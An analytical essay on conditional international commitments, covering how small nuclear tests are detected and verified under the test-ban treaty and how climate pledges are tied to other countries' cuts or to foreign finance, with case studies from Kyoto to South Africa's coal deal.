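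A seismic magnitude can be turned into a rough yield. For a bomb packed tightly into hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a Y of about 0.005, or 5 tons. Ten tons would give a magnitude of 2.95. The formula is only approximate at such small sizes, so the American figure is compatible with the recording.

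The explosion could have been much bigger if it took place in a large cavity of the kind Albert Latter had described in 1959. When American scientists tried his idea in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. With that much muffling, an explosion of nearly 400 tons could produce a shock of magnitude 2.75, and 400 tons is in the range that DiNanno said China was preparing to test. Muffling still concerns the United States. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment in which scientists set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test.

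But 5 tons of ordinary explosive in a mine would produce a similar shock, and a small earthquake might too. To tell larger explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare recordings from many stations and the relative strength of different kinds of wave, since an explosion pushes outwards in all directions while an earthquake slips along a fault. Few stations record a shock this weak clearly enough for that, and even identifying it as an explosion would not show whether it was nuclear. Kimball, citing the treaty organisation's statement and work by the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, calls the data on the 2020 event inconclusive. Yeaw may have other evidence, from satellites or intercepted messages, but governments rarely publish such material in a form that others can check.

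Some American officials were wrong about a similar signal in August 1997, when they suspected that a shock near Novaya Zemlya was a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and the CIA later accepted that no nuclear test had caused it. Researchers could show this because the shock was much stronger than the one in 2020 and stations in several countries had recorded it.

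### Why zero cannot be checked from outside

During the treaty talks, the nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct some very small explosions. The United States asked for a limit of a few pounds of TNT equivalent, Russia for about ten tons, and France for a hundred tons or more. They could not agree on a limit and settled on zero, much as Schelling's argument about recognisable limits would predict. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "nuclear explosion". The five powers understood it to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split.

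The physical difference between permitted and banned experiments is clear. In a permitted, subcritical experiment, engineers compress plutonium with ordinary explosive and the chain reaction dies out. If they use slightly more plutonium or compress it harder, the reaction grows and the experiment is banned. That reaction may release less energy than a pound of TNT, as in the American experiments of 1960. The ordinary explosive may weigh many times more than a pound, and a seismometer records the combined shock, so the two kinds of experiment look the same from outside.

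Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could send inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of a nuclear test. The inspectors would need to arrive within months, because they would look for gases such as argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. As Kimball notes, nobody can order such an inspection now, because nine states, including both the accuser and the accused, have not ratified the treaty. Even if one could be ordered, the most telling gases would be gone six years after June 2020.

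Governments can therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same weak evidence. Suppose analysts correctly flag 90% of small nuclear tests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless shocks. If a government initially saw a 50% chance that a shock at the Chinese test site was a nuclear test, it would be about 95% sure after a positive finding. A government that initially saw a 1% chance would be only about 15% sure. More data would bring their estimates closer, but little more exists for tests with very low yields.

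Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" would let the United States end its moratorium if it finds that another country has tested. A promise to match the other side works only when both sides agree on what the other side did. If the United States matched the explosion it believes China carried out in 2020, it would regard its test as a reply, but Russia and China, which deny having tested, would regard it as the first test by a major power since 1996. That would meet Putin's condition for resuming Russian tests. An American test small and secret enough to escape notice would send no signal.

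It is also unclear whether tests of this size matter enough to justify leaving. The US National Academies concluded in 2012 that Russia or China would need several multi-kiloton tests to field new kinds of strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect these tests. Very small tests could still help with safety or with adjustments to existing designs. Yeaw's predecessors argued in 2019 that secret tests had helped Russia develop short-range weapons, but outside experts contested this. Whether people can accept imperfect verification depends on whether they think rivals gain much from such tests.

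### The talks of autumn 2026

Several governments have sought ways to check whether an experiment crosses the line into a nuclear test. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. These could register neutrons from a chain reaction too small for a distant seismometer to detect. Non-governmental experts had suggested similar measures in 2005, when some states dismissed them as premature. On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States called for talks on "increasing the ability to detect tests of any yield", according to the Arms Control Association. A few days earlier Yeaw had said that Washington had already sent Russia and China detailed proposals that covered nuclear testing, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss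 Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been quietly raising the test allegation with China, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. On 6 October CNN reported discussions about letting the United States and China visit each other's nuclear sites. Accounts differed on who wanted the visits. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described an American push, while CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) repeated CNN's report that China had raised the idea first. Chinese officials denied this on 9 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon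 States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), stressed that the contacts were informal and that nobody had agreed to inspections.

The public exchanges were harsher. On 8 October Yeaw presented the American case at an event beside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The US mission advertised it by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw repeated the charges against China and Russia. He accepted that all five powers had agreed to ban any self-sustaining reaction, but argued that the monitoring system could not verify such a strict standard. He had a good case on the physics. But inspections that might help verify compliance are unavailable partly because the United States has not ratified the treaty, and governments would have less reason to refrain from testing if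 they came to believe that no norm existed.

On the same day, Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese delegation, told the committee that the consensus against testing "cannot be challenged", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). China has not ratified the treaty either. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, warned in the spring that a first test could start a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped" (Newsday, 2026). In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing might resume and that Russia would then respond, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

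Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting or managing nuclear weapons. Xi did not repeat the usual Chinese demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks, which leaves some room for an agreement on test sites. Trump has not withdrawn his October 2025 testing order, but the United States has not carried out a nuclear test under it.

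## Climate pledges conditional on what other countries do

Governments that suspended nuclear tests usually stopped first and kept the right to resume. On climate change, governments have more often promised to do more once other countries do more.

### The Senate's terms for joining Kyoto

In December 1997, governments were due to meet in Kyoto, Japan, to agree on the first binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. In July of that year, the U.S. Senate resolved in *S. Res. 98* (1997) that the United States should not sign any agreement limiting industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The Senate also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution is usually called Byrd-Hagel, after its main sponsors, the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican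 Chuck Hagel. It passed by 95 votes to none, according to the Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

The Kyoto negotiators could not meet this condition without breaking an earlier agreement. In Berlin in 1995, the members of the UN climate convention had decided that the coming protocol would add no new commitments for developing countries. Those countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and had promised in the 1992 convention to take the lead. The State Department hoped to bring up limits for developing countries after Kyoto, but the senators wanted limits for both groups to start at the same time.

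President Clinton set a looser condition. According to a resolution in the Wisconsin Legislature, he pledged on 22 October 1997 that the United States would accept no binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort". Senators immediately disagreed about whether his proposal satisfied Byrd-Hagel. In the Congressional Record, one senator read out the Senate's wording to argue that the proposal fell short, then noted that some colleagues had called it fully compliant.

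The Kyoto Protocol gave the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions and gave developing countries none. The Clinton administration said it would not send the protocol to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's 1998 report *Global Climate Change Treaty*. In November 1998 Argentina announced that it would voluntarily adopt a target, and the United States signed the protocol the next day. But Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the economy.

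Byrd-Hagel had no legal force, but ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The senators who wrote the condition could therefore judge whether other countries had met it and refuse to ratify if they had not. This made the condition a strong barrier to the United States joining a treaty. It gave developing countries only a weak incentive to accept binding limits, because the Senate could still reject the treaty under its second test, economic harm, which the senators had not defined.

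### Europe's offer of 20 or 30%

The European Union tried to avoid this all-or-nothing result. In March 2007 its heads of government made two promises, recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007). The first was "a firm independent commitment" to cut EU emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. The second was to cut them by 30% as part of a global agreement, provided that other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries to "contributing adequately".

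The leaders did not define "comparable" or appoint anyone to judge it. They wrote that developed countries should together cut emissions to about 30% below 1990 levels, but did not set each country's share. In practice, the EU would decide whether others had done enough. The European Commission, its executive body, would analyse the pledges, and the member governments would then have to agree on what to do.

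Whether two cuts are comparable can depend on the starting year. In 2009 the United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels. American emissions had grown since 1990, so this was only 3 or 4% below the 1990 level and looked far smaller than the EU's unconditional target of 20% below 1990. But the EU had cut its emissions by 7% between 1990 and 2005. Measured from 2005, the American offer was larger than the EU's unconditional target, which required a further cut of about 14%, but smaller than the 30% target the EU offered in return for comparable effort by others, which required about 25%.

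The global agreement was supposed to come at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. The summit produced only the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text under which countries listed targets they had chosen themselves. In its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), published the following May, the European Commission welcomed pledges from countries responsible for some 80% of emissions but concluded that the conditions for moving to 30% were "clearly not met".

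### What the higher target would have cost

The Commission went on to calculate what a 30% target would involve, because the recession had made both targets cheaper:

| Target for 2020 | Cost in 2020, estimated in 2008 | Cost in 2020, estimated in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | At least €70 billion (0.45% of GDP) | €48 billion (0.32% of GDP) |
| 30% | No figure given | €81 billion (0.54% of GDP) |

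Moving from 20 to 30% would thus cost an extra €33 billion in 2020, but the total would be only €11 billion more than governments had expected to pay for 20% when they adopted it. The Commission also expected cleaner air and savings of about €40 billion on oil and gas imports that year. But after the crisis, companies had less money to invest and banks were less willing to lend.

Much of the extra cut would come through the EU's emissions trading system, under which power stations and factories must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. One option was to hold back about 1.4 billion allowances from auction between 2013 and 2020. The Commission expected emissions within Europe to fall by 25%. Unused allowances from earlier years and credits for cuts abroad would cover the remaining five percentage points.

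The condition on other countries was partly meant to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when tighter rules in one place push production and its emissions to places with looser rules. The Commission estimated that if the EU moved to 30% while others kept to their lowest pledges, output in most energy-intensive industries would fall by about a further 1% or less, provided those industries kept their free allowances and other special measures. The evidence on whether European climate policy had already driven factories abroad was inconclusive. If the Commission was right, Europe could have moved first with only a modest loss of output in most of these industries.

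Even so, the EU did not move to 30%. The environment ministers of Britain, France and Germany argued publicly for the higher target in July 2010, but industry groups opposed it. In June 2011 Poland, which relied heavily on coal, blocked a statement by EU ministers that would have pointed towards deeper cuts by 2020. The Commission had called the step a "political decision", and governments that disliked the cost could cite the unmet condition as a respectable reason to refuse. The EU never formally withdrew the offer before 2020.

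By 2019 the EU's 27 current members emitted about a quarter less than in 1990, roughly the domestic cut that the Commission had associated with the 30% target. In 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses and grounded aircraft, their emissions were just over 30% below the 1990 level. Slow economic growth and cheaper renewable power had helped reduce emissions, as had policy. A 30% target adopted in 2010 might have produced deeper cuts, but it would have demanded far less than its opponents feared.

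### The ranges pledged after Copenhagen

Several other governments offered two figures or a range. Australia's conditions were the most specific. It promised to cut emissions by 5% from 2000 levels by 2020 in any case, and by up to 15 or 25% depending on what others did. In its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014), the Climate Change Authority, Australia's independent adviser, compared these conditions with the evidence.

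The government required an international agreement for a 15% target, under which the major developing economies would substantially restrain their emissions. Advanced economies would together have to cut theirs by 15 to 25% from 1990 levels, and the world would have to be on course to stabilise greenhouse gases at 510 to 540 parts per million. A 25% target required stabilisation at no more than 450 parts per million and cuts of at least 25% by advanced economies. To go above 5% at all, the government asked only for clarity about other countries' targets, credible commitments from the main emitters, and clear rules on accounting and carbon markets.

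The Authority found that other countries had met the easiest test, because all the major emitters had put forward goals for 2020 and governments had agreed in 2011 on a framework for reporting and checking progress. It found that they had not met the conditions for the 25% target. It could not decide whether they had met those for 15%, writing that "different readers legitimately might come to different conclusions". Studies put the world on course for about 550 parts per million, just outside the required range, and advanced economies on course for cuts of 12 to 18%, which overlapped with the required 15 to 25%.

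Four industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disagreed with the Authority even about the easiest test. They objected mainly that large developing countries had not committed to substantial restraint and that advanced economies had not matched Australia. The Authority replied that these requirements applied to the 15% and 25% targets. The groups were applying a stricter condition than the government had published.

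In 2013, a draft by Australia's Climate Change Authority called the government's target of a 5% emissions cut "inadequate". The environment minister, Greg Hunt, answered that he would not review the target until 2015 (Eco-Business, *Hunt sticks with emissions target*). Fraser (2014), the Authority's chair, recommended a cut of at least 15% in *Statement*, but the government kept the 5% target (International Business Times, *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*). The Authority later looked at newer evidence and again found that the conditions for going some way beyond 5% had been met.

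The government could ignore the finding without breaking its word. It had promised that it "will not increase" the target above 5% "until" certain things happened, but not that it would increase the target when they did. This entry condition, like Eisenhower's exit condition in 1958, permitted action without requiring it. Australia had published detailed criteria and assigned an independent body to apply them, but that body could only advise the government, which had come to office promising to abolish the country's carbon price.

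Japan made a bolder promise and did not set a lower target in case its condition was not met. In September 2009 its new prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, offered a 25% cut from 1990 levels by 2020 if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement with ambitious targets. They did not, and the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 then led Japan to shut down its reactors and burn more coal and gas. In November 2013 a later government replaced the 25% target with a cut of 3.8% from 2005 levels, which allowed emissions to rise about 3% above those of 1990. The unmet condition left Japan free to weaken its target, but the loss of nuclear power was the main reason it did so.

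New Zealand offered to cut emissions to 10 to 20% below 1990 levels. Its conditions included comparable efforts by other developed countries, suitable rules for counting forests and access to an international carbon market. In 2013 it adopted an unconditional target of 5% and never raised it to the conditional range. Norway promised to cut emissions by 30% by 2020 in any case, and by 40% if the major emitters agreed on cuts consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. It did not adopt the higher target. Norway also planned to buy emission reductions abroad, so a higher target would not necessarily have meant much deeper cuts at home.

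Canada tied its target to that of the United States alone. It promised to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, and said it would align this target with whatever the US Congress enacted. Its earlier goal had been 20% below 2006 levels, so matching the American target made Canada's slightly weaker. The US House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate abandoned the effort a year later, and Congress never enacted a target. Canada kept its 17% target but missed it. In 2020 its emissions were only about a tenth lower than in 2005, while American emissions had fallen by more than 17%.

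| | Promised in any case, by 2020 | Conditional figure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Never triggered, though emissions fell by about that much |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | 15 or 25% | Ignored: the official adviser found the test for exceeding 5% met, but the government kept 5% |
| Japan | Nothing at first | 25% below 1990 | Dropped in 2013 for 3.8% below 2005 |
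| New Zealand | Nothing at first, then 5% below 1990 | 10 to 20% | Never triggered |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | Never triggered |
| Canada | 17% below 2005 | Whatever the US Congress enacted | Never triggered, because Congress enacted nothing |

### Why no government moved to its higher figure

Several of these conditions depended on one another. Suppose ten equal countries each promise a 20% cut in any case and 30% if the other nine average at least 25%. No country has to do more if all ten stay at 20%, and every country's condition is met if all ten go to 30%. But to get from 20% to 30%, five countries would have to raise their targets before their own terms required it, because with only four at 30%, each remaining country would still face an average of 24.4% among the other nine. A conference can solve this problem by getting every country to move at once, as Copenhagen was supposed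 to do.

The real conditions were even less compatible. Australia's condition for a 25% cut was that advanced economies together cut their emissions by at least 25%. The Climate Change Authority quoted a range for these economies' combined cut, and the top of that range, 18%, roughly assumes that countries deliver their conditional pledges. If so, Australia's condition would have failed even if every rich country had moved to its higher figure. Australia's government had set the condition without knowing whether other countries' best offers could meet it.

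The conditional offers also gave other countries little reason to act. By the Authority's figures, the EU produced about 11% of the world's emissions in 2009, so the ten percentage points between its two targets amounted to a little over 1% of the world total. A large emitter that accepted costly limits in exchange for this extra European cut would have gained only a small reduction in warming from it. A halt to American or Soviet nuclear tests offered the other country far more, because it stopped a large part of the activity that country feared.

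The EU stopped attaching such conditions to its main targets. In 2014 it promised to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 whatever others did, and in December 2020 it raised the figure to 55%. To deal with leakage, it now puts a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, another option the Commission had discussed in 2010. Foreign exporters therefore face a cost if their governments don't price carbon, while the EU's target stays the same.

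### What others did when the United States left

If countries cut emissions mainly in return for other countries' cuts, an American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement should have led others to weaken their targets. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect on 4 November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Joe Biden 107 days later.

No other country left during that time. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed outside the agreement, joined it within months of Trump's announcement. In September 2020 China said it would become carbon neutral before 2060, and the following month Japan and South Korea promised net-zero emissions by 2050. That December the EU raised its target to 55% and Britain set one of 68%. Brazil and Mexico submitted new plans the same month which allowed higher emissions than their old ones, but both had presidents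 who favoured expanding the activities that caused those emissions.

This is only a limited test of reciprocity. The exit took effect the day after a presidential election in which Biden had promised to rejoin, so by December other governments expected the United States back. China's announcement is better evidence because it came while the election result was uncertain and more than three years after American policy had changed.

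The second departure, which Trump ordered in January 2025 on his first day back in office, provides a longer test. It took effect on 27 January 2026, and the United States is also due to leave the underlying climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Countries were due to submit their 2035 targets during 2025, so most wrote them knowing that the United States was leaving. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared for the November 2026 climate conference, counted 167 parties that had submitted new plans.

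China and the EU, two of the world's largest emitters, set targets in this period that did not depend on American action. In September 2025 China promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction across the whole economy. In November the EU set a target of cutting emissions by 66.25 to 72.5% from 1990 levels by the same year. Critics thought both targets were too weak. China's environment minister told other governments in June 2026 that the process would not stop "because of the absence of individual countries", according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

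Global totals worsened, but this does not necessarily mean that other countries were retreating, because total pledged cuts can fall simply when analysts remove the American pledge. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises, about 0.1°C more than a year earlier. UNEP attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, a separate UN report put pledged cuts by 2035 at only 6%, well below the previous year's estimate.

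The research group Climate Action Tracker offers a better comparison because it had already removed the American targets from its 2025 calculation. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as the year before. The remaining countries therefore had not weakened their targets enough to change the result, but they also had not made up for the loss of the American targets, which the group puts at 0.06 to 0.07°C. The group also found that climate action had essentially stalled for five years. Most of that period came before Trump's second term, so the American exit cannot be the main cause.

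Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, as countries that are rolling back climate action. These two are the most likely to have followed the American example, but both had domestic movements against climate policy before January 2025. New Zealand's current approach dates from a change of government in 2023, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025 after a long Conservative campaign against it. American policy may have made these steps easier, especially in Canada, where companies compete with American ones.

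Emissions in 2025 do not suggest a general retreat either. UNEP found that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, and that every other economy in the top 20 cut its emissions or slowed their growth. But a single year's emissions depend on weather, economic growth and past investment, and many governments would have changed policy too late to affect emissions in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that most governments had not made their targets depend on the United States. They also had their own reasons to keep cutting emissions, such as reducing fuel imports and air pollution or selling clean technology. If the Commission's leakage estimates are a guide, doing so while a competitor stops costs most industries little. By contrast, a government may feel much less able to hold off on nuclear testing while its rival tests new warheads. Some countries might still have promised more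 if the United States had stayed, and comparing their targets before and after the exit cannot rule that out.

Current promises remain far too small to meet the Paris goals. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), they would cut emissions by 11 to 15% from 2025 levels by 2035 if countries kept them in full. UNEP's scenario with the smallest overshoot of the 1.5°C limit requires a 45% cut.

### The Antalya conference

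COP31, the 2026 climate conference, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, reported that 197 nations were represented and that the US government stayed away for the second year in a row. Some delegates already hoped the United States would return after the 2028 election, since the Democrats had just won control of Congress.

The conference failed to agree on its main political text, but the dispute was between governments that had stayed in the process. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries objected to the lack of progress on finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), an account for the advocacy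 group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung mostly blame the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults.

Some governments made progress outside the formal talks. Around 80 countries endorsed a global target of meeting 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions backed plans to move away from fossil fuels. These groups could act without waiting for the United States or every government at the talks.

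Chatterjee and Kung report that delegates also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national climate plans, and that the subject moved automatically to the next session. Governments still choose different base years, types of target and ways of counting forests, so a government that made a new pledge conditional on "comparable" effort would again have to decide for itself what "comparable" meant.

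## Climate pledges conditional on finance

Members of the 1992 UN climate convention agreed that how far developing countries carried out their commitments would depend on whether rich countries supplied finance and technology. In their first NDCs for the Paris Agreement, many developing countries applied this principle by promising a smaller emissions cut in any case and a larger one only with support from abroad. The part that depends on support is called a conditional NDC.

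A conditional NDC takes effect only once a condition is met, like the pledges tied to other countries' emission cuts. But here the condition is a payment, which one rich government can make without waiting for every other government to act.

### A precise condition and a vague one

Ethiopia and Indonesia both measured their promised cuts for 2030 against a forecast of what they would emit without new climate policies.

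| | Ethiopia (2021 plan) | Indonesia (2022 plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast emissions in 2030 | 403.5 million tonnes | 2,869 million tonnes |
| Cut promised in any case | 14% | 31.89% |
| Total cut with support | 68.8% | 43.2% |
| Share of the total cut that depends on support | About 80% | About 26% |
| Support required | About $253 billion | Finance, technology and training, with no sum attached |

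Ethiopia's government estimated that its whole plan, including preparations for a hotter climate, would cost $316 billion by 2030. It said it would pay a fifth itself, leaving about $253 billion for others to pay, or some $25 billion a year. That is more than a fifth of the climate finance that rich countries reported for all developing countries in 2022. Ethiopia had little prospect of getting this money, even though donors could see exactly what it was asking for.

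Indonesia made its higher target conditional on support but did not specify how much. Its government can therefore always say that support fell short, and no donor can show otherwise. It could also declare the condition met after a modest payment if it wanted to move to the higher target anyway.

Neither government explained what it would do if it received only part of the money. If donors gave Ethiopia $100 billion, it might be committed to two-fifths of the conditional cut, to the cheapest projects on its list, or to nothing until the rest arrived. Partial funding is the normal case because finance usually comes project by project.

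### How common conditional plans are

*Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw et al., 2020) found that 136 of the first 168 plans were at least partly conditional on support. Many governments had specified their conditions poorly. The paper also concluded that the conditional parts would cost far more than rich countries had promised to provide.

Governments kept the two-part structure in their plans for 2035. The UN climate secretariat analysed 64 plans from the 2025 round, which covered about 30% of the world's 2019 emissions. According to the Nigerian news site TheCable, it calculated that these countries would emit about 17% less in 2035 than in 2019, and 19 to 24% less if they also carried out all their conditional pledges. Several of the countries are rich and do not ask for finance, so conditions matter more to the developing countries in the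 group than these totals suggest.

Most of the older conditions also still apply. According to Carbon Brief, only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by September 2025. The other countries with split targets changed neither the split nor the wording of the condition.

### What the conditional parts would add

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' promises with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The 2024 edition projected 2.8°C of warming this century if countries carried out only the unconditional parts of their plans, and 2.6°C if they carried out everything, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Nations must close huge emissions gap in new climate pledges*. The 2025 figures were 2.5°C and 2.3°C. In both years, including the conditional parts lowered projected warming by about 0.2°C.

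The policy institute IISD reports that the equivalent range of projected warming was higher, at 3 to 3.5°C, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, but UNEP has since changed its methods and warns against direct comparison.

The 2026 edition, published on 21 October, projects 2.8°C of warming if countries continue with current policies and 2.6°C if they deliver all their plans, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). Delivering only the unconditional parts should lead to a result between the two, so the conditional parts would probably prevent no more than 0.2°C. A year earlier, UNEP had estimated that moving from current policies to full delivery would prevent 0.5°C of warming, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

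The conditional parts would also add little to global emissions cuts. In the 2025 edition, the unconditional parts alone left emissions in 2030 12 billion tonnes above a path to 2°C, and the conditional parts closed only about two billion tonnes of that gap. The new edition expects a cut of 11 to 15% by 2035. If the two ends of that range represent plans without and with their conditional parts, those parts would save about 2.3 billion tonnes a year, or 4% of current emissions.

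Even if countries carried out every conditional pledge, the world would emit 6 billion tonnes more in 2035 than on UNEP's path to below 2°C, and 16 billion tonnes more than on its path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap to the 1.5°C path that UNEP used in 2025 would have been 25 billion tonnes. Joeri Rogelj, one of the report's lead authors, warned that the smaller gap was not a sign of progress. UNEP now uses a path with more warming because past delays had put the earlier one out of reach (Rogelj 2026).

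The conditional parts add so little because the largest emitters, including China, the United States and the EU, don't ask for money in return for their targets. But for a country like Ethiopia, the conditional part is most of the plan.

### The promise of 100 billion dollars

At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They attached their own condition, offering the money in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions" and openness about results. Rich and developing countries could therefore each wait for the other to go first. In 2015 governments extended the goal to 2025.

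The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps the most widely used count. It reported $83.3 billion for 2020, $89.6 billion for 2021 and $115.9 billion for 2022. By this count, rich countries met the goal two years late.

Critics object that the OECD counts loans at face value even though borrowers have to repay them. Loans made up about 69% of the public money in 2022. For example, a donor might lend $100 million for 20 years at 2% interest to a government that would otherwise pay 8%. The borrower would repay about $6.1 million a year. Discounted at 8%, those repayments are worth about $60 million today, so the donor has in effect given the borrower about $40 million. A loan at the market rate gives the borrower nothing in this sense, but the OECD can still count all of it.

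Donors also decide how much of a project to count as climate finance. A new road with better drainage might count in full, in part or not at all. The charity Oxfam adjusted for both problems and estimated the real value of climate finance in 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. Its estimate measures how much of a government's burden donors have taken over. The OECD's figure is a better guide to how much money was available for projects, since a solar plant needs upfront capital even if the owner later repays it.

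Disagreements can be much larger. When the OECD reported about $62 billion in climate finance for 2014, India's finance ministry answered that the only firm figure was $2.2 billion, the amount that dedicated climate funds had paid out. Governments had never agreed on a definition of climate finance that could settle the dispute.

### The promise of 300 billion

Governments set the next goal in November 2024 in Baku, Azerbaijan. They agreed that rich countries would take the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and called on everyone, including private investors, to raise the total to $1.3 trillion. Developing countries had asked for the larger sum as the main goal, and India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the result an "optical illusion".

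The new goal is about two and a half times what rich countries provided in 2022, but the rules for counting are looser. Developing countries contribute part of the money that the World Bank and other development banks lend. Under the old goal, the OECD counted only the share of this lending that it could attribute to rich countries. The Baku decision allows governments to count all of it, along with voluntary contributions from countries such as China. Some of the apparent increase will therefore come from counting money that was already being provided.

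Within weeks of taking office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled $4 billion that the United States had promised to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects in developing countries. That autumn UNEP called for a "massive increase" in financial and technical support to developing countries, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming*.

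### Why a missed payment rarely becomes a broken pledge

Rich countries missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 and 2021, but no country broke a promise to pay a set share, because they had made the promise jointly and never divided it up. Researchers have proposed national shares based on income and past emissions. The United States fell furthest behind by those formulas, but its government had never accepted them. The $300 billion goal has no national shares either.

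The evidence also arrives late. The OECD published its figure for 2020 in July 2022. A finance minister who had planned a project around the goal would have gone through two more national budgets before learning of the shortfall, and even then would have learned only the total.

A developing country that receives no money can leave the conditional part of its plan undone without breaking its pledge. Since few plans name a payer or a deadline, its government never has to announce that the condition has failed. The higher target stays in the plan, unmet, until a new plan replaces it.

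The Paris Agreement does little to expose such failures. It obliges countries to submit plans and pursue measures aimed at achieving them, but not to succeed. Rich countries must provide finance, but the agreement doesn't set an amount for each. Every two years, countries report on their progress, and developing countries are expected to list the support they have received. Independent experts check these reports, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target, or the support it gave to others, was adequate.

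Observers also cannot tell from emissions whether the money arrived. If an economy grows more slowly than its government forecast, emissions may fall below the conditional target without any foreign help. Rogelj notes that the countries now on course to meet their targets have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. In such cases, a missed payment would not affect whether the country meets its target.

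### South Africa's coal deal

Donors tried to fix some of these weaknesses with Just Energy Transition Partnerships (JETPs), in which a group of donors offers a coal-dependent country a stated sum to change its electricity system. The donors commit at the start, whereas Ecuador had earlier set its own price for leaving oil in the ground.

South Africa signed the first partnership in November 2021 with Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the EU. Its partners offered $8.5 billion over three to five years to help it close old coal plants sooner, build renewable power and create jobs in mining regions. A year later the government estimated that the full programme would cost about $98 billion over five years. The offer covered less than a tenth of this. Only about 4% of it was grants, and most of the rest was loans and guarantees.

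France and Germany soon agreed to lend €300 million each. They lent the money to the national treasury for general use, based on policy reforms, rather than releasing it as each plant closed. Eskom, the state company that generates most of the country's electricity, could not easily borrow more itself because the treasury had taken over much of its debt in 2023 and restricted its new borrowing in return.

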